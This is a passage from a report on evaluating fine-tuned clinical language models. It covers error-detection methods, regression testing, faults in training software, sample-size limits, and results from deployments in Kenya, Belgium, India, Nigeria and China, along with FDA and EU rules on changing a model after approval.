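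These errors also limit automatic claim checks, in which software compares each claim in an answer with a knowledge base. A false entry can make a false claim look well supported. Even with an accurate knowledge base, the checks can't detect what an answer leaves out, and they may pass advice that is true in general but wrong for a patient with kidney disease.

Comparing a whole answer with a reference text takes less work but is less reliable. For example, adding "not" to a recommendation reverses its meaning but hardly changes its similarity score. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) reports that 37.5% of GPT-4's answers, 64.6% of Claude's and 14.6% of Gemini's were very similar to the reference but contradicted it.

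### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Software can check whether a case resembles the data on which the developers tested the model, instead of judging the model's answer. One way is to convert each image into the list of numbers that the model uses internally and measure how far that list is from those of the nearest familiar images. The software refers the case to a doctor if this distance is greater than it is for, say, 95% of a separate set of familiar images. It will therefore also refer about 5% of ordinary cases.

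Akhtar and Tanveer used a detector of this kind, choosing for each model the measure that best predicted errors in validation. On the same collection of clinical photographs, the detector referred 83.2% of cases with one model, 40.3% with another, 4.2% with MedSigLIP and 0.9% with the fourth. All four models had been calibrated on magnified skin images, so the photographs were unfamiliar to the detector in every test. The fourth model's sets of possible diagnoses included nearly every diagnosis, so its low referral rate didn't mean that it could diagnose conditions from the photographs.

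An alarm doesn't show how much harm a change will do, either. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) studied eight business supply-chain tasks before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Standard detectors found a change in all eight, but the loss of coverage ranged from 0.1 to 77.1 percentage points. The tasks used a much simpler kind of model and didn't involve patients, so the exact figures won't carry over to medicine.

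These detectors also can't find errors on familiar cases. If a guideline changes the treatment for a common infection, the patients will look the same as before, and the detectors won't refer any of them.

### Comparing the adapted model with its base

Running the adapted model and its base on the same cases shows which answers fine-tuning has changed. Software developers call this a regression test. This comparison requires no labels. Clinicians then need to judge only the changed answers, because an answer that stayed the same can't have become worse.

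Keng and Sun compared how well Llama 3.1 and UltraMedical could decide whether a word in a hospital note was medical jargon. On 2,990 examples, Llama was right 58.8% of the time and UltraMedical 53.1%. They disagreed on 565 examples, of which Llama got 368 right and UltraMedical 197. A reviewer could have found every error that UltraMedical made and Llama did not by reading only those 565 examples, or 19% of the total.

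In 367 of the 368 new errors, UltraMedical had called an ordinary word jargon, so a reviewer would have noticed the pattern after a few dozen. Some of these errors are debatable, because an automatic filter helped decide which words counted as ordinary, and those words included "addiction" and "tablet". Keng and Sun caution that, because of details of UltraMedical's training, they cannot attribute the difference to medical data alone.

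The researchers used McNemar's test to assess whether such a difference could be due to chance. If fine-tuning had made no real difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either model, and a split of 368 to 197 would be extremely improbable. With a small test set, even a worrying split may be inconclusive. For example, if 12 answers became worse and 4 became better, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The hospital should still read the 12 worse answers, since one new dosing error may matter more than four better-worded summaries.

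Comparing the two models' answers misses every error that both models make. Keng and Sun's test had about 1,035 such errors, nearly three times the number of new ones. Free-text answers are also harder to compare because nearly all of them will differ in wording. Software then has to identify which differences change the meaning, and a mistake can hide a new error.

### Faults in the training software

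Sometimes the training data are sound and the error is in the software that processes them. Training loss can still fall steadily, because the model is learning from whatever the software gives it. Tran and Dang (2026), in *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, looked for such faults by running the same clinical fine-tuning in PyTorch, a standard tool, and in numbat, independent software they had written themselves. They used LoRA to train a small Qwen3 model on 168,574 medical questions with written explanations.

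The comparison exposed 17 faults, although every measure of training had looked normal. The most damaging was in the layout of the training text. Chat models use special markers around the user's question and the model's answer, and one version of the software used a generic layout instead of Qwen3's own. This changed the loss on unseen examples by 0.15, about 500 times the effect of two arithmetic faults. For comparison, the loss fell by 0.37 between the first evaluation and the end of training.

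Another fault made the software evaluate the original model without its LoRA correction. The score on unseen examples never improved, so training seemed to have failed. A hospital whose software had this fault might discard a good model, or approve one after testing the wrong version.

Most hospitals couldn't afford to write a second set of training software, but Tran and Dang recommend two checks that take little work. The first is to run the untrained model through two existing implementations and compare its loss on the same examples, which takes minutes. In their study, the corrected versions agreed to six decimal places. The second, which would have caught the layout fault, is to compare the exact tokens that each implementation produces for a few records, including where the answer begins and where the software cuts off long text.

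Many of the 17 faults involved numbat, so developers who use only standard software would probably encounter fewer faults. The researchers tested only one small model and didn't measure whether its medical answers were correct. The fault in the text layout is the most relevant to hospitals, because each project must set up its own layout even when it uses well-tested software.

### What a small test can rule out

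However well the automatic checks work, clinicians also need to review a random sample of answers, because some errors show no warning sign. The size of the sample limits what they can conclude. If the true rate of serious errors is $p$, the chance of finding none in $n$ random cases is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a model makes serious errors in 1% of cases, the chance of seeing none in 300 cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A test with no serious errors in 300 cases therefore rules out rates much above 1%, with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 1%. If the hospital used the model for 10,000 patients a year, a 1% rate could mean 100 serious errors a year. When a test has no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives the approximate upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, the hospital would need about 3,000 cases without an error.

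The calculation assumes that the 300 cases represent future patients and that the reviewers notice every serious error. If the reviewers notice only 80%, the true rate could be about 1.25%. The developers also must not use the same cases to choose between versions of the model, because the chosen version may have done well on them by chance.

The reference answers also need checking. *ClinicalBench* (2026) describes a review of 120 test questions about hospital records that found problems in 78. In 16 of these, the reference answer was the opposite of what was in the chart. One answer was that a patient did not have a certain kind of swelling, although the examination had found it in both legs. Many of the other problems arose because software had misread clinical language, for instance by taking "history of heart failure" to mean that the heart failure was over.

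A random sample of 300 also provides little information about small groups. If 5% of the patients need an interpreter, the sample will include about 15 of them. Even if the model makes no serious errors on those 15, its true rate of serious errors for the group could be as high as 18%. If it were 18% for them and zero for everyone else, the overall rate would be 0.9%, low enough for the model to pass.

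A subgroup audit needs a minimum number of cases from each group that matters, such as children, patients with a rare disease or those scanned on an older machine. If the model makes no serious errors in 59 cases from a group, the hospital can rule out a serious error rate above about 5% for that group. The hospital should choose the groups before it sees the results, because if reviewers divide the patients in enough ways, some group will look bad by chance.

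### Which checks to combine

For a new adaptation, the evidence supports checking the training software first, since a fault there would make every later result misleading. Developers can then compare the adapted model with its base to show clinicians where fine-tuning has made it worse. Recalibration comes next, followed by a review of unseen representative cases and extra cases from small groups. No study has tested all these steps together.

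The table shows the estimated expert time if a clinician takes five minutes per case, fine-tuning changed the meaning of about 100 answers, and four groups each make up 5% of the patients. The random sample already contains about 15 patients from each group, so the test needs 44 more from each group.

| Check | Cases for clinicians to read | Clinician hours |
|---|---|---|
| Text layout and untrained model's loss | None | 0 |
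| Changed answers | 100 | 8 |
| Calibration and abstention threshold | 200 | 17 |
| Unseen representative cases | 300, each read by two clinicians | 50 |
| Extra cases from four small groups | 176, each read by two clinicians | 29 |

The total is about 104 hours, or between two and three weeks of one clinician's working time, not counting any meetings to settle disagreements. Ruling out an error rate above 1% instead of 5% in each of the four groups would raise the time for the extra cases from 29 hours to 190. A hospital that can't spare the time could use the model only for the groups it has tested.

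Measuring semantic entropy, checking answers with a second model and detecting unfamiliar inputs all take extra computing but little expert time. These methods are useful for deciding which answers a clinician should read first, but none is reliable enough to be the only check on an answer.

Later versions should take less work to check, because clinicians can compare each one with the last approved version and read only the answers that changed. They will still need some new cases, because developers may have used the old ones to correct the model. Serious errors that affect fewer than one patient in 100 may appear only when the hospital monitors the model in live use.

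## Evidence from clinics and hospitals

Studies in live care can show whether staff will read a model's advice, have time for it or act on it, which tests on stored cases can't. But the largest of these studies used general-purpose models without fine-tuning them. The table lists the main systems in this section.

| System | Model | Weights changed? | What researchers or operators measured |
|---|---|---|---|
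| AI Consult, Nairobi | GPT-4o | No, prompts only | Clinicians' errors and patients' outcomes |
| Saint-Luc hospital assistant, Brussels | Qwen3-235B | None reported, uses retrieval | Use and voluntary ratings |
| Noora Health triage, India | A prompted language model with fixed rules | None reported | Nurses' corrections |
| UlizaMama, Kenya | Llama 3 | Yes | Number of questions answered, accuracy of sorting |
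| MamaBot-Llama and Vax-Llama, Nigeria | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Yes, with LoRA | Physicians' ratings of answers to test questions |
| Med-Go and Huaxi Hongyi, China | Hospital-built models | Not stated | Scale of use, hours saved |

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice, see most patients. Whenever a clinician finishes part of a patient's record, Penda's AI Consult tool sends the notes to GPT-4o. The prompt includes a summary of Kenyan guidelines and some worked examples. The model returns green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician may open, or red for a warning the clinician must acknowledge. Because Penda relies on prompts instead of fine-tuning, it can easily switch to another model.

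In early 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Outside physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had it, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits. These figures imply that the physicians found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

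The tool had little effect on clinicians' behaviour at first. In the first month, the share of visits that ended with a red warning still unresolved was only slightly lower among clinicians who could see the warnings than among those who couldn't. Penda then appointed enthusiasts at each clinic, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues. Unresolved warnings became much less common, and the reduction in errors grew. Clinicians also learned to avoid triggering the warnings, and the share of their visits with an initial red warning fell from 45% to 35% over the study.

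Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in the summer of 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with the same symptoms, an unplanned transfer to hospital or a missed diagnosis. Research assistants telephoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the panel knew which clinicians had the tool.

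Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. The table gives adjusted odds ratios, where a number above 1 means the outcome was more common with AI Consult.

| Outcome | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55–1.08 |
| Hospital admission or death | 0.77 | 0.30–1.94 |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | 1.74 | 1.28–2.36 |
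| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | 1.71 | 1.25–2.34 |
| Correct use of antibiotics | 0.86 | 0.48–1.55 |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 0.85 | 0.67–1.08 |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, but the adjusted odds of failure were 23% lower, probably because clinicians with and without the tool were unevenly spread across clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without it, while at the Pipeline clinic the numbers were 90 and 585. The adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and between clinicians. The confidence interval still includes the possibility of no effect, so the trial doesn't show that AI Consult helped patients. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer and 1 more treatment failures per 1,000 patients.

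Reviewers linked none of the 33 serious adverse events to the tool. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, said in a statement from the NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre that the study shows AI "can be integrated safely into real clinical workflows". His claim is a little stronger than those in the paper, where the researchers caution that the trial was too small to detect rare harms. With no related events in about 4,700 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,600, estimated by dividing 3 by the number of patients. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

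### Why fewer errors may not change outcomes

Most patients in primary care recover even if the clinician makes a mistake. In the trial, about 98% had no treatment failure. Suppose that every failure came from a treatment error and that the tool prevented 13% of those errors, as in the earlier study. Failures would then fall from 20 per 1,000 patients to about 17.4. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall from 20 to 10. The usual formula for the number of patients needed in each group is

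$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two failure rates, and the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With rates of 2.0% and 1.74%, $n$ is about 42,600. The researchers allowed for the similarity of patients who see the same clinician by multiplying by 1.5, which would bring the total for both groups to about 128,000. A trial with fewer than 10,000 patients could therefore easily miss a benefit of the size that the earlier study suggests.

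Care may also have improved less than the notes suggest. Physicians in both studies judged what clinicians had written, and in the trial the software let clinicians copy the model's suggestions into the record, so a better written treatment plan doesn't prove that the patient received better treatment. The trial found no clear improvement in the use of antibiotics or antimalarials, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure and child malnutrition, which more directly reflect the care patients received.

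Clinicians also often did not fully follow good advice. The panel rated 92% of the 1,000 red warnings as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 19.5% of them fully and 57.3% partly. Unlike the earlier study, which used coaching and rankings, the trial added no incentives to use the tool. It also began four days after that study ended, in many of the same clinics, so some clinicians in the control group may already have learned from AI Consult.

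Some benefits would take longer than 14 days to appear. Michigan Public (2026) describes a later visit in which Njeri, a clinical officer, heard an unusual sound in an infant's chest. She credits AI Consult with the referral that led to a diagnosis of a heart defect. Such a case could matter greatly to one family without visibly changing a two-week average, but we can't tell from one clinician's account how often this happens.

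The tool may be worth its cost even if it doesn't improve short-term outcomes. Running the model cost about $0.04 per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by an average of $0.15. These figures exclude the cost of building, maintaining and supervising the software.

### A hospital assistant in Brussels

The Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, built an assistant into its electronic records and ran it on the hospital's own computers. The assistant uses Qwen3-235B, a large open general-purpose model, and retrieves the patient's notes, outside letters, hospital procedures and medical papers. In *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025) studied whether clinicians would use the assistant and what for. They report no fine-tuning and didn't measure patient outcomes or time saved.

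In a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, 18 used the AI tool daily and five stopped after trying it. The hospital then opened it to all its physicians, nurses and students. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 people started 14,910 conversations, mostly to find information, summarise records or draft notes. Only 11% of the conversations were about clinical decisions.

Users could rate each reply and explain what was wrong with it. In the pilot they rated 47 of 815 replies (5.8%), but in routine use they left 190 ratings, for under 1% of replies. The volunteers in the pilot were probably keener and knew someone was watching. Griot and colleagues conclude that voluntary ratings are not enough to supervise a system in routine use.

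A simple calculation supports them. Users sent 20,225 messages in those five months. If 2% of the replies had contained a serious error, that would have been about 400 replies, but users left only 100 negative ratings for any reason. Complaints could also fall because the model had improved, because clinicians had stopped checking it, or just because they were busy. If clinicians had instead read 190 replies chosen at random and found errors in 5% of them, the hospital would have known the error rate to within about three percentage points.

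Even the ratings that users did leave were a poor guide to the quality of the answers. One physician rated a reply positively but commented that it had described an eye operation incorrectly. Another approved an answer that recommended a bone-density check for a patient on tamoxifen, but commented that the drug strengthens bone. A dashboard that counted only positive and negative ratings would have recorded both as successes.

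The comments were more useful for finding causes. In the pilot, omissions were the most common reason for a negative rating. In one case, the assistant left out pathology results because the hospital's software hadn't indexed them correctly. Fine-tuning the model wouldn't have fixed this. The only reported hallucination was a statement that doctors were considering palliative care, which was true but not yet in the record.

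Before changing the model, the hospital tests the new version on MedQA and on its own tasks. A group of experienced physicians then uses it in real work for a fixed period before the hospital releases it to everyone. The physicians' trial is probably the more useful check, since Epifano's fine-tuned models could give much worse advice while their MedQA scores barely changed.

### Fine-tuned models in use

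The largest well-described service with a fine-tuned model is PROMPTS, run in Kenya by the non-profit Jacaranda Health. It sends text messages to pregnant women and new mothers and answers their questions. According to AWS's *jacaranda health case study*, Jacaranda first taught Llama 3 to understand Swahili, then trained it on more than a million health questions and answers. Jacaranda Health's *Model Card for UlizaLlama*, a related model, describes Swahili pretraining followed by fine-tuning with LoRA. *Demo*, a conference paper on the maternal-health model, UlizaMama, reports more than 12,000 questions a day and an automatic auditor that checks the quality of live answers.

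The model answers about 70% of the questions, and nurses take the urgent or complicated ones. Jacaranda's technology director says the model sorts questions by type and urgency with 90–93% accuracy, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's page about its grant to Jacaranda. At 12,000 questions a day, that would put 840 to 1,200 in the wrong category. Many of those mistakes may be harmless, such as filing a question about diet under general health. The dangerous mistakes are those that keep urgent questions from reaching a nurse, and the overall accuracy doesn't show how many there are.

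The foundation also reports that women enrolled in PROMPTS were 20% more likely to complete the recommended prenatal visits. But the service sends appointment reminders too, and nurses answer many of the questions, so the figure doesn't show how much the model or its fine-tuning contributed.

A Nigerian study, *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues, 2026), compared fine-tuned models with their base model on written test questions rather than in live conversations. HelpMum, an organisation that runs WhatsApp chatbots for mothers, used LoRA to make two models from Llama 3.1. Two physicians rated answers to 100 questions on maternal health and 100 on vaccination without knowing which model had written them. They also flagged medical errors, safety concerns and advice that didn't suit the setting.

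| Subject | Training examples | Flags, base model | Flags, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maternal health | Over 36,000, about 32% curated by clinicians | 14 | 7 |
| Vaccination | Over 9,000, about 89% written by GPT-4o from web pages | 13 | 38 |

The improvement in maternal health could be chance. If each of the 21 flags were equally likely to come from either model, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 7 would occur about 19% of the time. The deterioration in vaccination, where safety concerns rose from 3 to 15, is much harder to explain by chance. Most of the concerns involved the cold chain, the refrigeration that keeps vaccines usable. One reviewer noted that the fine-tuned model had underestimated time limits on using a prepared vaccine during a power cut.

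The physicians' overall preference scores didn't reveal the problem, because they were almost the same for the fine-tuned vaccination model (4.16) and its base (4.14). A health service that relied on these scores alone could have released the more dangerous model. Ajibade and colleagues suggest that better training data explains the difference between the two subjects. This is plausible, but the maternal-health model also had four times as many examples. Both physicians worked for HelpMum, so a repeat by outside reviewers would be valuable.

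Hospitals in China have put their own models into wide use. China Daily's *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* (2026) reports that Med-Go, developed by doctors at East Hospital in Shanghai, runs in 46 community health centres and more than 30 other major hospitals. At West China Hospital in Chengdu, a documentation tool built on the hospital's Huaxi Hongyi system produced more than 1.1 million records in 2025. The hospital estimates that the tool saved over 300,000 hours of paperwork, or about 16 minutes per record. These are the hospitals' own figures, and neither hospital reported patient outcomes or described how it trained its models.

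Some doctors in Shanghai were reluctant to use Med-Go because it could take 20 to 40 seconds to respond, and uptake also depended partly on whether the department head supported it. AI Consult's responses were also slow when many Penda clinicians used it at once, so Penda's engineers brought the average response time below three seconds. A fine-tuned model with better answers could therefore have less effect on care than a weaker one that responds before the consultation ends.

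A hospital could isolate the effect of fine-tuning by randomly assigning clinicians to the base model or the fine-tuned model, with the same interface, retrieval and staff training for both. The Penda trial used this kind of randomisation, but it compared using an AI tool with using none. Without such a trial, a fine-tuned system's good results may be due to the reminders, the coaching or the nurses, and its bad results may be due to slow software.

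Reports of a fine-tuned language model harming a patient in live use are hard to find. This is weak evidence of safety, because few services that use these models publish their errors or check a random sample of answers. Most detailed accounts of failure come from teams that were already looking for problems.

### Silent trials and live monitoring

In a silent trial, a model runs on live patient data, but staff don't see its output. Clinicians treat patients as usual, and researchers later compare the output with what happened. This safely reveals faults that don't appear in tests on stored cases. Lang1, for example, predicted readmission from completed discharge notes. In a working hospital, a note might be unfinished when staff need the prediction, and a silent trial would reveal this.

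Penda's software has a shadow mode, which runs AI Consult without displaying its warnings. Penda used it for the control group during the first study to see which visits would have ended with an unresolved warning if nobody had intervened. Comparing these visits with those of clinicians who had the tool showed how little those clinicians were responding to it. A silent trial alone can't measure that response, because nobody sees the advice. It also can't show whether staff will become careless once they trust the model.

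After launching a model, a hospital has to watch for drift, a gradual or sudden change in the patients, the records or the model itself that makes its answers less reliable. Corrections that staff make during normal work are more informative than voluntary ratings. Noora Health, a non-profit, uses a language model to find emergencies among messages from new and expectant mothers in India. Nurses see which messages it flags and can overrule it. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) reports that the current version has sorted 152,421 messages and flagged 28,535 of them. Its over-escalation rate was 17.8%, and missed emergencies did not become more common.

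Noora first asked the model to decide whether a message was an emergency, using a list of danger signs in the prompt. Now the model only identifies the symptoms, and fixed rules written by clinicians make the decision. The clinicians have added 48 rules without changing the prompt, so they don't have to repeat an expensive evaluation each time. This design also makes errors easier to trace, because a nurse can see whether the model missed a symptom or a rule was wrong.

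Suppose that nurses usually overrule 18% of emergency flags and the system raises 500 in a week. They would overrule about 90, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{500 \times 0.18 \times 0.82} \approx 8.6$$

A week with more than 116, three standard deviations above the average, would be very unlikely by chance and should prompt an investigation. The cause might be a change in the model, a new nurse with stricter standards, or an outbreak that changed the messages.

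Running the same set of old cases every week helps to distinguish these causes. If the answers change, something in the model, the prompt or the software has changed, and if they don't, the patients or the staff probably have. The hospital also needs to update the correct answers whenever a guideline changes, or outdated advice will still count as correct.

Keeping a model fixed avoids unexpected changes, but the model becomes outdated. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes a tool at UC San Diego Health that summarised patients' notes with the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and one unchanging prompt. That model could handle only 8,192 tokens of input and output combined, a small fraction of what current models accept. Studies of live care take so long that their results often describe models hospitals would no longer choose, such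 as GPT-4o in the Penda trial.

### Rules on changing a model after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it analyses medical images. The law exempts some software that gives clinicians recommendations based on patient records, provided they can independently review the reasons for each recommendation. The maker of a regulated device generally needs new FDA clearance or approval before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and fine-tuning could easily be such a change.

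A predetermined change control plan, which Congress authorised in 2022, lets the FDA approve specified changes in advance. In guidance it finalised in December 2024, the agency asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the new data, the retraining, the tests a new version must pass and how the maker will release it.

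A company with a model that finds collapsed lungs on X-rays might plan to retrain it for a new brand of scanner. The plan could require testing the model on 1,000 unseen images from that scanner and allow a release only if it found at least 90% of the collapsed lungs. If the model passed, the company could make the update without another submission. Teaching the same model to find lung cancer would normally fall outside the plan, because it would give the device a new intended use. A plan can also allow different versions at different hospitals, which would suit local fine-tuning, but the maker must describe beforehand the limits on how the versions may differ.

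In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation applies to software with a medical purpose. If a device needs outside certification, its maker must get the certifying body's approval for changes that could affect safety or performance. Hospitals can use an exemption for devices they build and use themselves. Saint-Luc notified the Belgian regulator of its assistant as an in-house device, so it could develop and update the system under its own quality controls. The exemption requires the hospital to review its experience of clinical use and correct problems, which is difficult if it relies on voluntary ratings. The hospital also can't transfer the device to another legal entity, so a European hospital couldn't use the exemption to distribute a model as widely as Med-Go.

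Under its AI Act, the EU is phasing in additional requirements for high-risk systems, including many medical devices. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the law. For systems that continue to learn after release, the act exempts changes that the maker specified and documented at the first assessment, much as an American change control plan does. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system it bought can take on the maker's legal duties, so it should find out whether fine-tuning a commercial product would count as a substantial modification before starting the work.
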